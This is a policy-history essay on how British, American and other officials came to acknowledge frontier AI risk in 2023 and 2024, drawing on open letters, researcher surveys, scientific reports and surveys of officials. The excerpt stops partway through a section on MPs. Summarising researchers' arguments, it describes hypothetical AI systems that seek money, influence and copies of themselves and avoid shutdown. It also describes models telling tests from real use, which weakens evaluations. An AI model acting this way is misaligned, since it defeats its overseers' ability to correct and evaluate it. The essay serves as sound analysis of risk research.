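# Government understanding of frontier AI risk in 2023 and 2024: how officials' awareness changed and what drove it

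## Background: what governments thought before 2023 and what it means to understand a risk

Frontier AI is the British government's term, in use since 2023, for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Most are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Some scientists and philosophers had argued for years that far more capable systems could help people cause mass harm or could escape human control. Before ChatGPT, governments mostly treated these dangers as remote. By the end of 2024, officials in Britain, the United States and elsewhere had named them in policy papers, an executive order and joint declarations. ("Officials" here means elected legislators, ministers, political appointees, civil servants and their staff.) It is harder to establish whether officials' understanding of the dangers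 grew as quickly as their use of the terms for them.

In March 2023, the UK government's policy white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) said it was "premature to take specific regulatory action" on large language models. Seven months later, on 1 November, representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

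In March ministers were deciding about rules, while in November the signatories described a danger without binding themselves to any rules. These positions are compatible, and Britain's government held both. Shortly before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the country's answer was "not to rush to regulate", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Between the two dates, governments mainly changed how prominently they named severe risks.

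### What officials could see for themselves

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper by Britain's science department for the Bletchley summit that did not count as official policy, explained how companies build one. During pre-training, developers run the program through millions or billions of documents. At first it guesses each next word at random, and an automatic procedure adjusts it after its mistakes. By the end, it predicts the next word of a randomly chosen document better than people do. Developers then fine-tune the program by training it further on carefully chosen examples, which suit it to particular jobs and steer its answers towards what the company and its users want.

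A model acquires its abilities through training, not from code that programmers write by hand. Researchers have found scaling laws, which are regularities that link the amount of computation and data used in training to a model's accuracy at predicting the next word. These laws have held over many orders of magnitude, but they do not predict which particular abilities a larger model will have, and users have often discovered abilities after release that the developer had missed. An official who asked a company in 2023 what its next model would be able to do could therefore not expect a full answer, even from an honest company.

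ChatGPT made such a model available to officials and the public alike. By early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, according to Ritchie and colleagues, and they could see for themselves that it could hold a conversation, summarise a long document or write working code. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, also showed how quickly these models were improving. It scored at about the level of the median person on calculus questions, where GPT-3.5, only months older, had scored below most people.

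First-hand use of the models provided only limited evidence of danger. The same models confidently gave false answers, and attempts in 2023 to make them carry out long tasks on their own mostly failed. An afternoon with a chatbot could persuade a minister that the technology was advancing quickly, but it could not show whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen or whether a later model would escape its operators' control. The first question required specialist testing, and the second depended partly on arguments about systems that did not yet exist.

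### Misuse, loss of control and related terms

Misuse means people using an AI system to do harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making weapons. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct.

The worry about control starts with training. Developers shape a model's behaviour using the examples they have, and they need that behaviour to carry over to situations they did not foresee. Researchers call the work of matching a system's behaviour to human intentions "alignment". Programmers can connect a model to a web browser and other tools, so that it takes long sequences of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each one. A mismatch then leads to bad actions as well as bad answers, and a capable enough system might carry on despite attempts to stop it. The main disputes are over how likely that is and how soon a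 system could do it.

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. "Existential risk" also covers other permanent catastrophes. Misuse or loss of control could in principle cause extinction, but most cases of either would be far less severe, so an official can fear AI-assisted cyberattacks without accepting that AI might kill everyone. The Bletchley signatories named both misuse and "issues of control" but did not mention extinction.

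Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Some official definitions set a higher bar. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) described a machine with all the intellectual capacities of a human being. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China went further, defining AGI as systems at or above human level in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as the trade outlet MeriTalk reported. An official who calls AGI distant may therefore mean only that AI meeting one of the stricter definitions is distant.

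A compute threshold is the number of calculations used to train a model above which a rule applies. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Compute thresholds are practical because regulators can count calculations far more easily than they can measure danger. They also exempt nearly everyone except the handful of companies that carry out the most expensive training runs. British ministers had raised a similar idea in the March 2023 white paper, suggesting that developers might have to report models over a certain size.

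The weakness of a compute threshold is that it measures what goes into a model, and the same input produces a more capable model each year. The science department cited research which found that better algorithms roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train in one year would take about an eighth as many three years later, and would fall below the threshold with the same abilities.

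### The official view before ChatGPT

British legislators had heard the case for severe AI risk well before 2022. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out that case in his book *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned publicly that full AI could end the human race. On 19 July 2017 Bostrom spoke in Parliament at an evening meeting on the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?" *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*, from the APPG for Future Generations, an informal cross-party group of members of both houses, records the meeting. The astronomer Lord Rees chaired it, and the other speakers included a former deputy chief technology officer at the White House.

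The Lords had appointed their committee on AI three weeks earlier. Its members received 223 written submissions, questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions, visited the London laboratory DeepMind, and took a lesson in programming a neural network, the kind of software that language models are built on. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk contributed to one of the submissions (Beard, 2017, *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). In April 2018 the committee reported that it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It meant prejudice in automated decisions, the power that large companies gain from data, and lost jobs.

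Their reason was that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI, citing the written evidence of one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge. This was a fair description of 2018, when the systems in use each did a narrow task. It was a weaker reason to set the question aside, because slow progress in the past is weak evidence about the pace to come, and the committee did not say what would count as a warning sign. The members did address misuse, urging researchers to be alert to malicious uses of their work and asking the government to study AI in cybersecurity.

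American officials approached the subject through national security. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security specialists led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. Its final report of 1 March 2021 ran to 756 pages, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). In the opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warned that the country "is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They expected states, criminals and terrorists to use AI for cyberattacks and cheap "smart weapons". Their remedy was to develop more AI sooner, and they wanted $40 billion for research so that the United States would stay ahead of China. The letter takes misuse very seriously, but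 every threat it describes has a human adversary behind it, and it leaves out loss of control.

In September 2021, the UK government acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI in its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make the country an AI superpower. On page 60 of about 65, it said that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Two of the strategy's ten actions for governing AI followed from this. The government would coordinate an assessment of long-term safety across departments, and work with security officials and researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. This emphasis did not last. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, a government policy paper asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks" (quoted by Ritchie and colleagues).

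Before 2023, several officials knew the argument for severe risk from AI and a few had endorsed it in writing, but it had almost no effect on what governments did.

### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Saying that officials "understood" a risk can mean at least four things. Attention means that they spend time on the subject, whatever they believe about it. Acknowledgement means that they state that the risk exists, either personally or in documents they publish. Technical understanding means that they can explain how the risk would arise and what evidence bears on it. Government capacity means that the government, as an institution, has the staff, access and tools to check claims about AI systems for itself. Governments did not use these categories themselves, and they serve here only as an aid to reading the evidence.

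The Lords committee of 2017 and 2018 clearly paid attention to AI without coming to understand its severe risks. Its members spent months on AI and heard from people who study existential risk, then judged the severe risks too unrealistic to dwell on. They had a lesson in programming a neural network, but it did not equip them to explain how control of AI might fail, and they had no means of testing a model. The pattern continued after ChatGPT's release. In early 2024 another Lords committee reported on large language models, and its chair, Baroness Stowell, warned the government against missing opportunities out of caution over "far-off and improbable risks", as quoted in LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI*.

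Britain's 2021 strategy acknowledged the risk, but the government had little capacity to deal with it. Ministers promised to evaluate the government's technical expertise, which suggests that they did not yet know how much it had. Britain later responded to that gap by setting up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models.

Different aspects of government understanding require different kinds of evidence. Hearings and briefings are good evidence of attention, and their transcripts sometimes show technical understanding or a lack of it. Government papers and joint declarations establish acknowledgement, but drafters negotiate every line, so outsiders can infer little about a minister's beliefs from a signature. Surveys and interviews are better evidence of individual belief, though the people who agree to answer may not be representative. Governments'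 own tests of models are the best evidence of capacity. AI researchers' views provide the only baseline for judging officials' understanding, though they are not evidence of that understanding.

Officials learned much of what they knew about frontier AI from the companies that built the models, which knew the most about them but also had a stake in the outcome. Critics call the danger industry capture, meaning that companies shape the views of regulators, or the rules they set, to the companies' advantage. When a minister starts to speak of catastrophic risk after meeting the heads of AI companies, observers cannot tell from those words alone whether the minister has learned something true, absorbed a sales pitch, or both.

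### Chronology, November 2022 to December 2024

Ritchie and colleagues supply most of these dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; signatories of an open letter call for a six-month pause in training more powerful models; Britain publishes its AI white paper |
| May 2023 | Scientists and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on extinction risk; company heads meet officials at the White House and Sunak in Britain |
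| June 2023 | Sunak announces an international AI safety summit |
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and agree the Declaration; Britain launches its AI Safety Institute |
| February 2024 | The British government responds to the consultation on its white paper |
| March 2024 | The European Parliament passes the EU's AI Act, in force from August |
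| May 2024 | Governments hold a second summit, in Seoul; scientists release an interim international report on AI safety |
| July 2024 | The Labour Party wins the British general election |
| 19 November 2024 | The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urges Congress to fund a programme to build AGI |

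## What AI experts believed at the time: open letters, surveys and scientific reviews

How well officials understood AI risk has to be judged against what researchers believed at the time. An official who doubted the danger would have been uninformed if nearly all researchers agreed on it, but some doubt would have reflected the field accurately if they were divided. Researchers recorded their views in open letters, surveys and scientific reviews in 2023 and 2024, and those views differ by format.

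### Two open letters

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after the release of GPT-4. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write safety rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm from AI.

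By 31 March more than 1,500 professors and 1,800 chief executives had signed the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), and the total later passed 31,000. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks.

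Signing the letter committed a person to fairly little. The institute's staff had drafted it with advice from Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. Everyone else first heard of it when the institute invited them to sign. The institute conceded that some signatories disagreed with parts of the letter, and that someone had maliciously added false names before publication. The case for a pause also rested on several worries, including propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", most of them phrased as questions, so a researcher who feared only propaganda could sign alongside one who expected extinction. The pause would not have affected existing products or most AI research.

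The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a narrower statement on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence was that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested using one sentence because more people could agree to it than to a letter. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did over 100 professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few politicians also signed, including the US congressman Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister.

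This sentence is much clearer than the pause letter about what its signatories feared, but it contains no probability, date or mechanism. It does not mention loss of control, so a signatory might have had an engineered pandemic in mind. Someone who put the chance of extinction at only 1% could also sign in good conscience, because a 1% chance of eight billion deaths is an expected toll of 80 million, roughly that of the Second World War. The statement shows that several hundred prominent people thought the risk too large to ignore, but not what the researchers who did not sign believed.

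### The survey of 2,778 researchers

Surveys can include those researchers and collect numerical estimates from them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the largest survey of the period in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. They found 18,459 working email addresses, offered respondents $50, and kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract mainly people who worried about AI. They received 2,778 responses (15%).

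Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the results also cover futures in which people survive but lose any say over what happens to them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version under the same title in October 2025. It adds the share of respondents who gave each outcome at least a 10% chance.

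| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Spread of the middle half | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points | 41% |

Headlines in January 2024 reported this as researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But 5% was the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are lined up from lowest to highest. If 26 of 100 researchers said 1%, 27 said 5%, 20 said 10%, ten said 20% and 17 said 60%, the median would be 5%. Yet the average would be about 16%, 47 of the 100 would have said at least 10%, and the middle half of the answers would run from 1% to 20%. These invented answers closely match the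 real ones to the question about AI advances with no time limit. If the 17 most worried researchers raised their estimate from 60% to 95%, the median would still be 5%.

About half the field gave an estimate of 5% or less, nearly half gave 10% or more, and at least a quarter gave close to 20% or more, so 5% was not a shared estimate.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Respondents asked about extinction caused by losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those asked about extinction caused by AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Grace and colleagues had assigned the questions at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation for the difference.

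Forecasts of when AI would overtake people were even more sensitive to how the question was asked. The researchers defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, a similar-sounding milestone, the 50% date moved to 2116. Half of the respondents named a year for a given probability, and they put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away.

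Comparisons over time are more reliable because the wording stayed the same. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey, little more than a year later. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by one year. The 2023 survey drew on researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave similar answers to the rest.

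Researchers' estimates of the danger did not rise between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%. A separate question asked how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be in the long run, and the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. After a year that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, researchers expected powerful AI sooner but were no more pessimistic about its effects. Many researchers had already reported a worry about extinction in 2022, before officials began to talk about it in 2023.

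Other surveys, which Grace and colleagues review, mostly found less alarm. In a 2022 forecasting study, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts on AI, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risk, and 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In a survey of computational linguists the same year, 36% found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Of 216 computer science professors who answered a poll in 2023, 72% were optimistic about how AI would turn out and 17% were pessimistic. The questions differ too much to compare directly, but a sizeable minority of each group was worried.

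### Objections to the survey

Several researchers thought the design of the AI Impacts survey had produced the alarm it reported. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that some questions required people to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything, and that almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the sample left out the leading AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had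 taken money from funders tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied in the same article that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. She gave a longer defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have left in protest at the questions on extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median estimate of 5% as everyone else, so people already preoccupied with the risk cannot have produced that figure.

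The survey has a strong defence against criticism of who answered it. Dietterich's objection applies to the question about long-run effects but not to the three extinction questions, which do not ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. On Mitchell's suspicion, the journal version reports that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

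The survey is good evidence that serious concern was common among AI researchers, but not of how large the danger was. Grace says that the forecasts are unreliable and that it is unclear which disasters respondents had in mind. In one experiment by other researchers, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace reasonably doubts that AI researchers who wrote 5% meant some tiny fraction, since they could have written 0% or 1%, but their answers were still guesses.

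Experts may disagree partly because some know the arguments better than others. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. (P(doom) is researchers' slang for the probability of catastrophe.) This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

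### What experts asked governments and companies to do

Researchers who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on precautions. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on 50 possible safety practices, which the Centre for the Governance of AI ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023. The Centre invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build AGI should adopt a given practice. Support reached 98% for several, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits.

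Respondents agreed less strongly with practices that would have given governments a role. On a scale from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement, testing for dangerous capabilities scored 1.9, registering large training runs with a government scored 1.1, and notifying a government before releasing a powerful model scored 0.9. Company staff rated notification at 0.5 and academics at 1.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Across all 50 practices, however, company staff were the most supportive group.

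These results come from a hand-picked sample, about half of it from the companies themselves. Schuett and colleagues also suspected that the abstract wording had raised agreement, because it is easier to support audits in principle than an audit by a named auditor with the power to block a release. Officials could fairly conclude that specialists in AI safety agreed on a common list of precautions, but not that AI researchers in general did.

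*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors, set out the mechanism that the one-sentence statement had left out. They posted it as a preprint in October 2023 and published it in *Science* in May 2024. Most were AI researchers, some of them from leading Chinese universities, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was also a co-author.

They argued that trained behaviour may not carry over to new situations, and that developers reward a system for behaviour they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. A system that can act on its own might therefore pursue a goal nobody intended. If sufficiently capable, it might also seek money, influence and copies of itself on other computers, and try to avoid being shut down, because all of these would help with almost any goal. Humans might also hand over control themselves, because companies and armies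 that insisted on checking every AI decision would lose to rivals that did not. In the extreme case, they wrote, the result could be "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

They did not say how likely this was, and acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how such risks arise and how to manage them. They argued for acting anyway because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They said developers should have to show that their plans kept risks within acceptable limits, and governments should be ready to license the most capable systems and halt their development. They also thought existing government plans barely addressed autonomous systems.

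The weakest step in the argument is from existing software to a system capable enough to overcome human opposition. Bengio and colleagues conceded that current systems lacked important abilities and that nobody knew how long these would take to develop. But they asked readers to take seriously the possibility that such a system would be developed in the 2020s or 2030s.

### The dissenters

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in interviews and posts during 2023 that language models learn from text alone, have little grasp of the physical world and cannot really plan, and that human-level AI would need different designs. He thought nobody could usefully regulate the safety of machines whose design was still unknown. He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He said that people want power because evolution made them a social species, and that engineers would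 build AI systems with other objectives and with safeguards.

Much of LeCun's view is compatible with what Bengio and Hinton believed. All three thought that the models of 2023 were too limited to take over anything. They differed on how soon that would change, and on whether a system needs a drive to dominate in order to be dangerous. Bengio argued that a system could be dangerous without such a drive if it had a goal that human interference would obstruct. LeCun answered that designers could choose the goals well enough, but alignment researchers had not yet shown how to do this.

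LeCun also accused the heads of leading AI companies of encouraging fear of extinction to get regulation that would shut out competitors, especially those who release their models for anyone to download. The companies did have that incentive, but Meta, LeCun's employer, released its own models this way and had an equally clear interest in opposing such rules. The accusation also fits the company heads who signed the May 2023 statement much better than it fits university professors or anonymous survey respondents.

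Other critics thought the whole debate focused on the wrong harms. Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, and the linguist Emily Bender had written a well-known paper in 2021 on the dangers of large language models, together with Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The pause letter cited it in its first footnote as evidence of profound risks from "human-competitive intelligence". Within days, the four replied that they had not argued this. They were concerned about harms from what people and companies were already doing, which included using other people's work without consent, exploiting poorly paid workers, flooding the public with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few firms. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds made the products seem more impressive and drew attention away from those responsible for the harms. They also wanted regulation,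 but of companies' present conduct, starting with a duty to disclose the data used to train their models.

Those who warned of extinction replied that societies can deal with several risks at once. Societies can worry about several risks, but ministers' time and research budgets are limited, and the AI Impacts survey partly supports the critics. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information such as deepfakes ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme", behind scenarios including inequality, authoritarian control and biased decisions. But misuse worried researchers about as much as many present harms did, with 73% seeing substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI helping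 dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

### The interim scientific report of May 2024

Governments needed an account that people on different sides of this argument could accept, and they commissioned one at Bletchley. Bengio chaired the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which had 75 expert contributors, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The contributors ranged from Russell, who had long warned about loss of control, to Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Bengio kept company representatives out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest.

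The group agreed that AI capabilities had advanced rapidly by many measures and that developers understood little about how their own models worked. They also agreed that tests could reveal dangerous abilities but could easily miss them, and that no known technique could guarantee that a model was safe. They broadly agreed that the systems of the day were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. They found no strong evidence that existing models helped people develop biological weapons more than the internet did, though they considered larger threats from future models hard to rule out.

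The experts disagreed about the future of AI. Some expected progress to slow down, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but worth attention because it would be so severe. The report traces many of these differences to expectations about how fast AI would advance and how well society would respond. It also explains that argument alone was unlikely to settle them because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the probability of losing control.

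Bengio put his name to this document and to the *Science* paper in the same month. In the *Science* paper, he and 24 co-authors of his choosing wrote that humanity might irreversibly lose control of AI. In this document, written with a panel that governments had nominated, he could go no further than calling the likelihood of extreme failures highly contentious. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative, still recorded his concern that the tone was excessively negative.

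### What was common ground, and what changed later

By mid-2024 a large part of the field accepted that severe risks from AI deserved public effort. In the AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Most specialists wanted outside scrutiny of the leading companies, and many critics of the extinction debate wanted regulation for other reasons. Experts were divided on whether AI progress should slow down. Asked in the same survey what pace would make them most optimistic, 35% of respondents chose slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster.

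Experts were far from agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was, when it might come or how it ranked against present harms. In the largest survey, close to half of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more. An official in 2023 who dismissed this risk as science fiction was therefore further from expert opinion than one who said that scientists expected AI to threaten human survival, though that was also an overstatement.

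Later reviews recorded more change in the evidence than in the balance of expert opinion. The full *International AI Safety Report*, published by Bengio's group in January 2025, still found that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". It added that since May 2024 researchers had seen modest progress towards the capabilities an AI system would need to undermine human control, including better programming skills.

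The February 2026 edition reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models during 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. The interim report had found no strong evidence of this risk. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. The experts still judged that current systems could not escape human control and still disagreed about future ones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in April and May 2026, found that both groups expected AI to have a larger overall impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

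## What officials said when asked: surveys, interviews and briefings

Pollsters asked officials mostly about jobs, privacy, misinformation and regulation, and they reached few national politicians. They rarely asked officials how likely AI was to cause human extinction, as they had asked AI researchers. Campaigners who briefed legislators and their staff did raise extinction, and two of these campaigners published accounts of their meetings. This evidence shows fairly clearly how much officials thought they knew about AI, but much less clearly what they believed about its worst dangers.

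### Interviews before ChatGPT

Nathan and Hyams's *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021) provides a baseline from before ChatGPT. Between late 2019 and 2020, the two University of Warwick researchers interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from campaign groups and companies. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes and covered the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years and how well governments could deal with them.

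The interviewees had little faith in existing arrangements. One interviewee who had written AI policy did not know how governments would respond to a sudden international crisis involving AI. Several thought that governments would take a danger seriously only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior government adviser made the same prediction about pandemics, noting that the United States had changed its view of security threats only after the attacks of September 2001.

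Interviewees explained the neglect by saying that agencies struggle to win steady funding for rare events and that states put their own interests first. A former government researcher blamed legislators' lack of time, comparing them to "single parents with three jobs". Vocabulary was another obstacle. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and thought "tail end risk mitigation" might be better received. Three to four years before the Bletchley Declaration, another interviewee, who had left the civil service for a non-profit, hoped that in three to five years a general could hear the words "existential risk" without taking the speaker for "a doomsday prepper".

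A sentence about risk in an official text may reflect the beliefs of one member of staff. One interviewee, who lobbied legislators, described working with a senior congressional aide who had come to believe that Congress should take certain catastrophic risks more seriously. The interviewee helped the aide change a few words in a directive, and as a result a significant sum was to go to research on the ethics of the subject. The interviewee said that the aide's employer, a member of Congress, "doesn't really actually care or understand these issues".

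Nathan and Hyams do not generalise from their sixteen interviews, which can show the range of opinion but not how common each opinion was. They started with trusted contacts and found other interviewees through them, which probably favoured people who already cared about the subject. If even these people found catastrophic risk awkward to raise with their superiors, most officials had probably given it less thought.

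### Local officials in the United States

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two waves of a survey that used the same questions, one before and one after the release of ChatGPT. The respondents were elected officials in counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls local and state officials, drew the samples at random and collected 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The paper dates the first wave to April and May in its summary and to May and June in its methods section, but either way it ended months before ChatGPT's release.

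| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI: all respondents | 56% | 74% | +18 |
| Government should regulate AI: Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Government should regulate AI: Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% | +20 |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% | −15 |

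The rise in support for regulation is too large to be explained by sampling error. For two simple random samples of these sizes, the standard error of the difference is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 524 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 504), or about 2.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 5.7 points, so support among all such officials probably rose by between 12 and 24 points. This margin accounts only for random sampling error, not for any difference between the kinds of official who chose to reply in each year.

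Republicans moved further than Democrats, but the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant in Hatz and colleagues' regression. Different people answered each wave, so the survey cannot show which officials changed their minds or why. By the second wave, officials had seen ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause, and the one-sentence statement on extinction came out while CivicPulse was collecting answers.

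The questionnaire contained no questions about extinction or loss of control, so the gloomier view of AI's long-term effect does not show that local officials had come to fear a catastrophe. The omission is a little surprising, because the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker concerned with existential risk, paid for the fieldwork. The closest questions were about war. Across both waves, 56% of respondents expected AI to make a war between great powers more likely, and 24% did not know. Larger majorities expected more surveillance (83%), more misinformation (69%) and worse data security (64%). An official who thought AI would be bad for the country until 2100 might have had any of these harms in mind.

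It is also unclear how far officials' more specific expectations changed. Hatz and colleagues asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050 on 17 items, from jobs to mental health, showing each respondent ten at random. In their main analysis, they counted "don't know" as a neutral answer and found no significant change on any of the 17. In a second analysis, they used the rest of the data to estimate what the "don't know" group would have said. With these estimates, expectations changed significantly on five items, all for the worse: jobs, quality of life, the US economy, US democracy and misinformation.

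AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk stayed the same between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, so local officials were not following a shift in expert opinion. They were more likely reacting to AI products, news coverage, or worries that many researchers had long held and had begun to voice in public.

Most of the policies these officials favoured had little to do with frontier AI. Stricter data privacy rules had the most support (80%), followed by retraining for people who lose their jobs to automation (76%). Rules to make sure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair had 72% support. These might cover a model that could help someone build a weapon, but would also cover a faulty program for sorting job applications. Republicans and Democrats expected similar harms from AI and disagreed mainly about what government should do.

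Of the officials surveyed, 30% felt adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, while 52% did not. Most (57%) thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years. The municipal officials in the sample typically served places of about 5,000 people, so they had little reason to study frontier models. Hatz and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for state or federal officials, who had more say over the companies that build these models.

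### Members of Parliament and congressional staff

YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs, about one in six, online from 3 to 31 May 2023 for Appraise, a network of people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) describes the sample as representative of the House of Commons. Only 23% of the MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Given the sample size, the true share among all MPs was probably between 15% and 31%.

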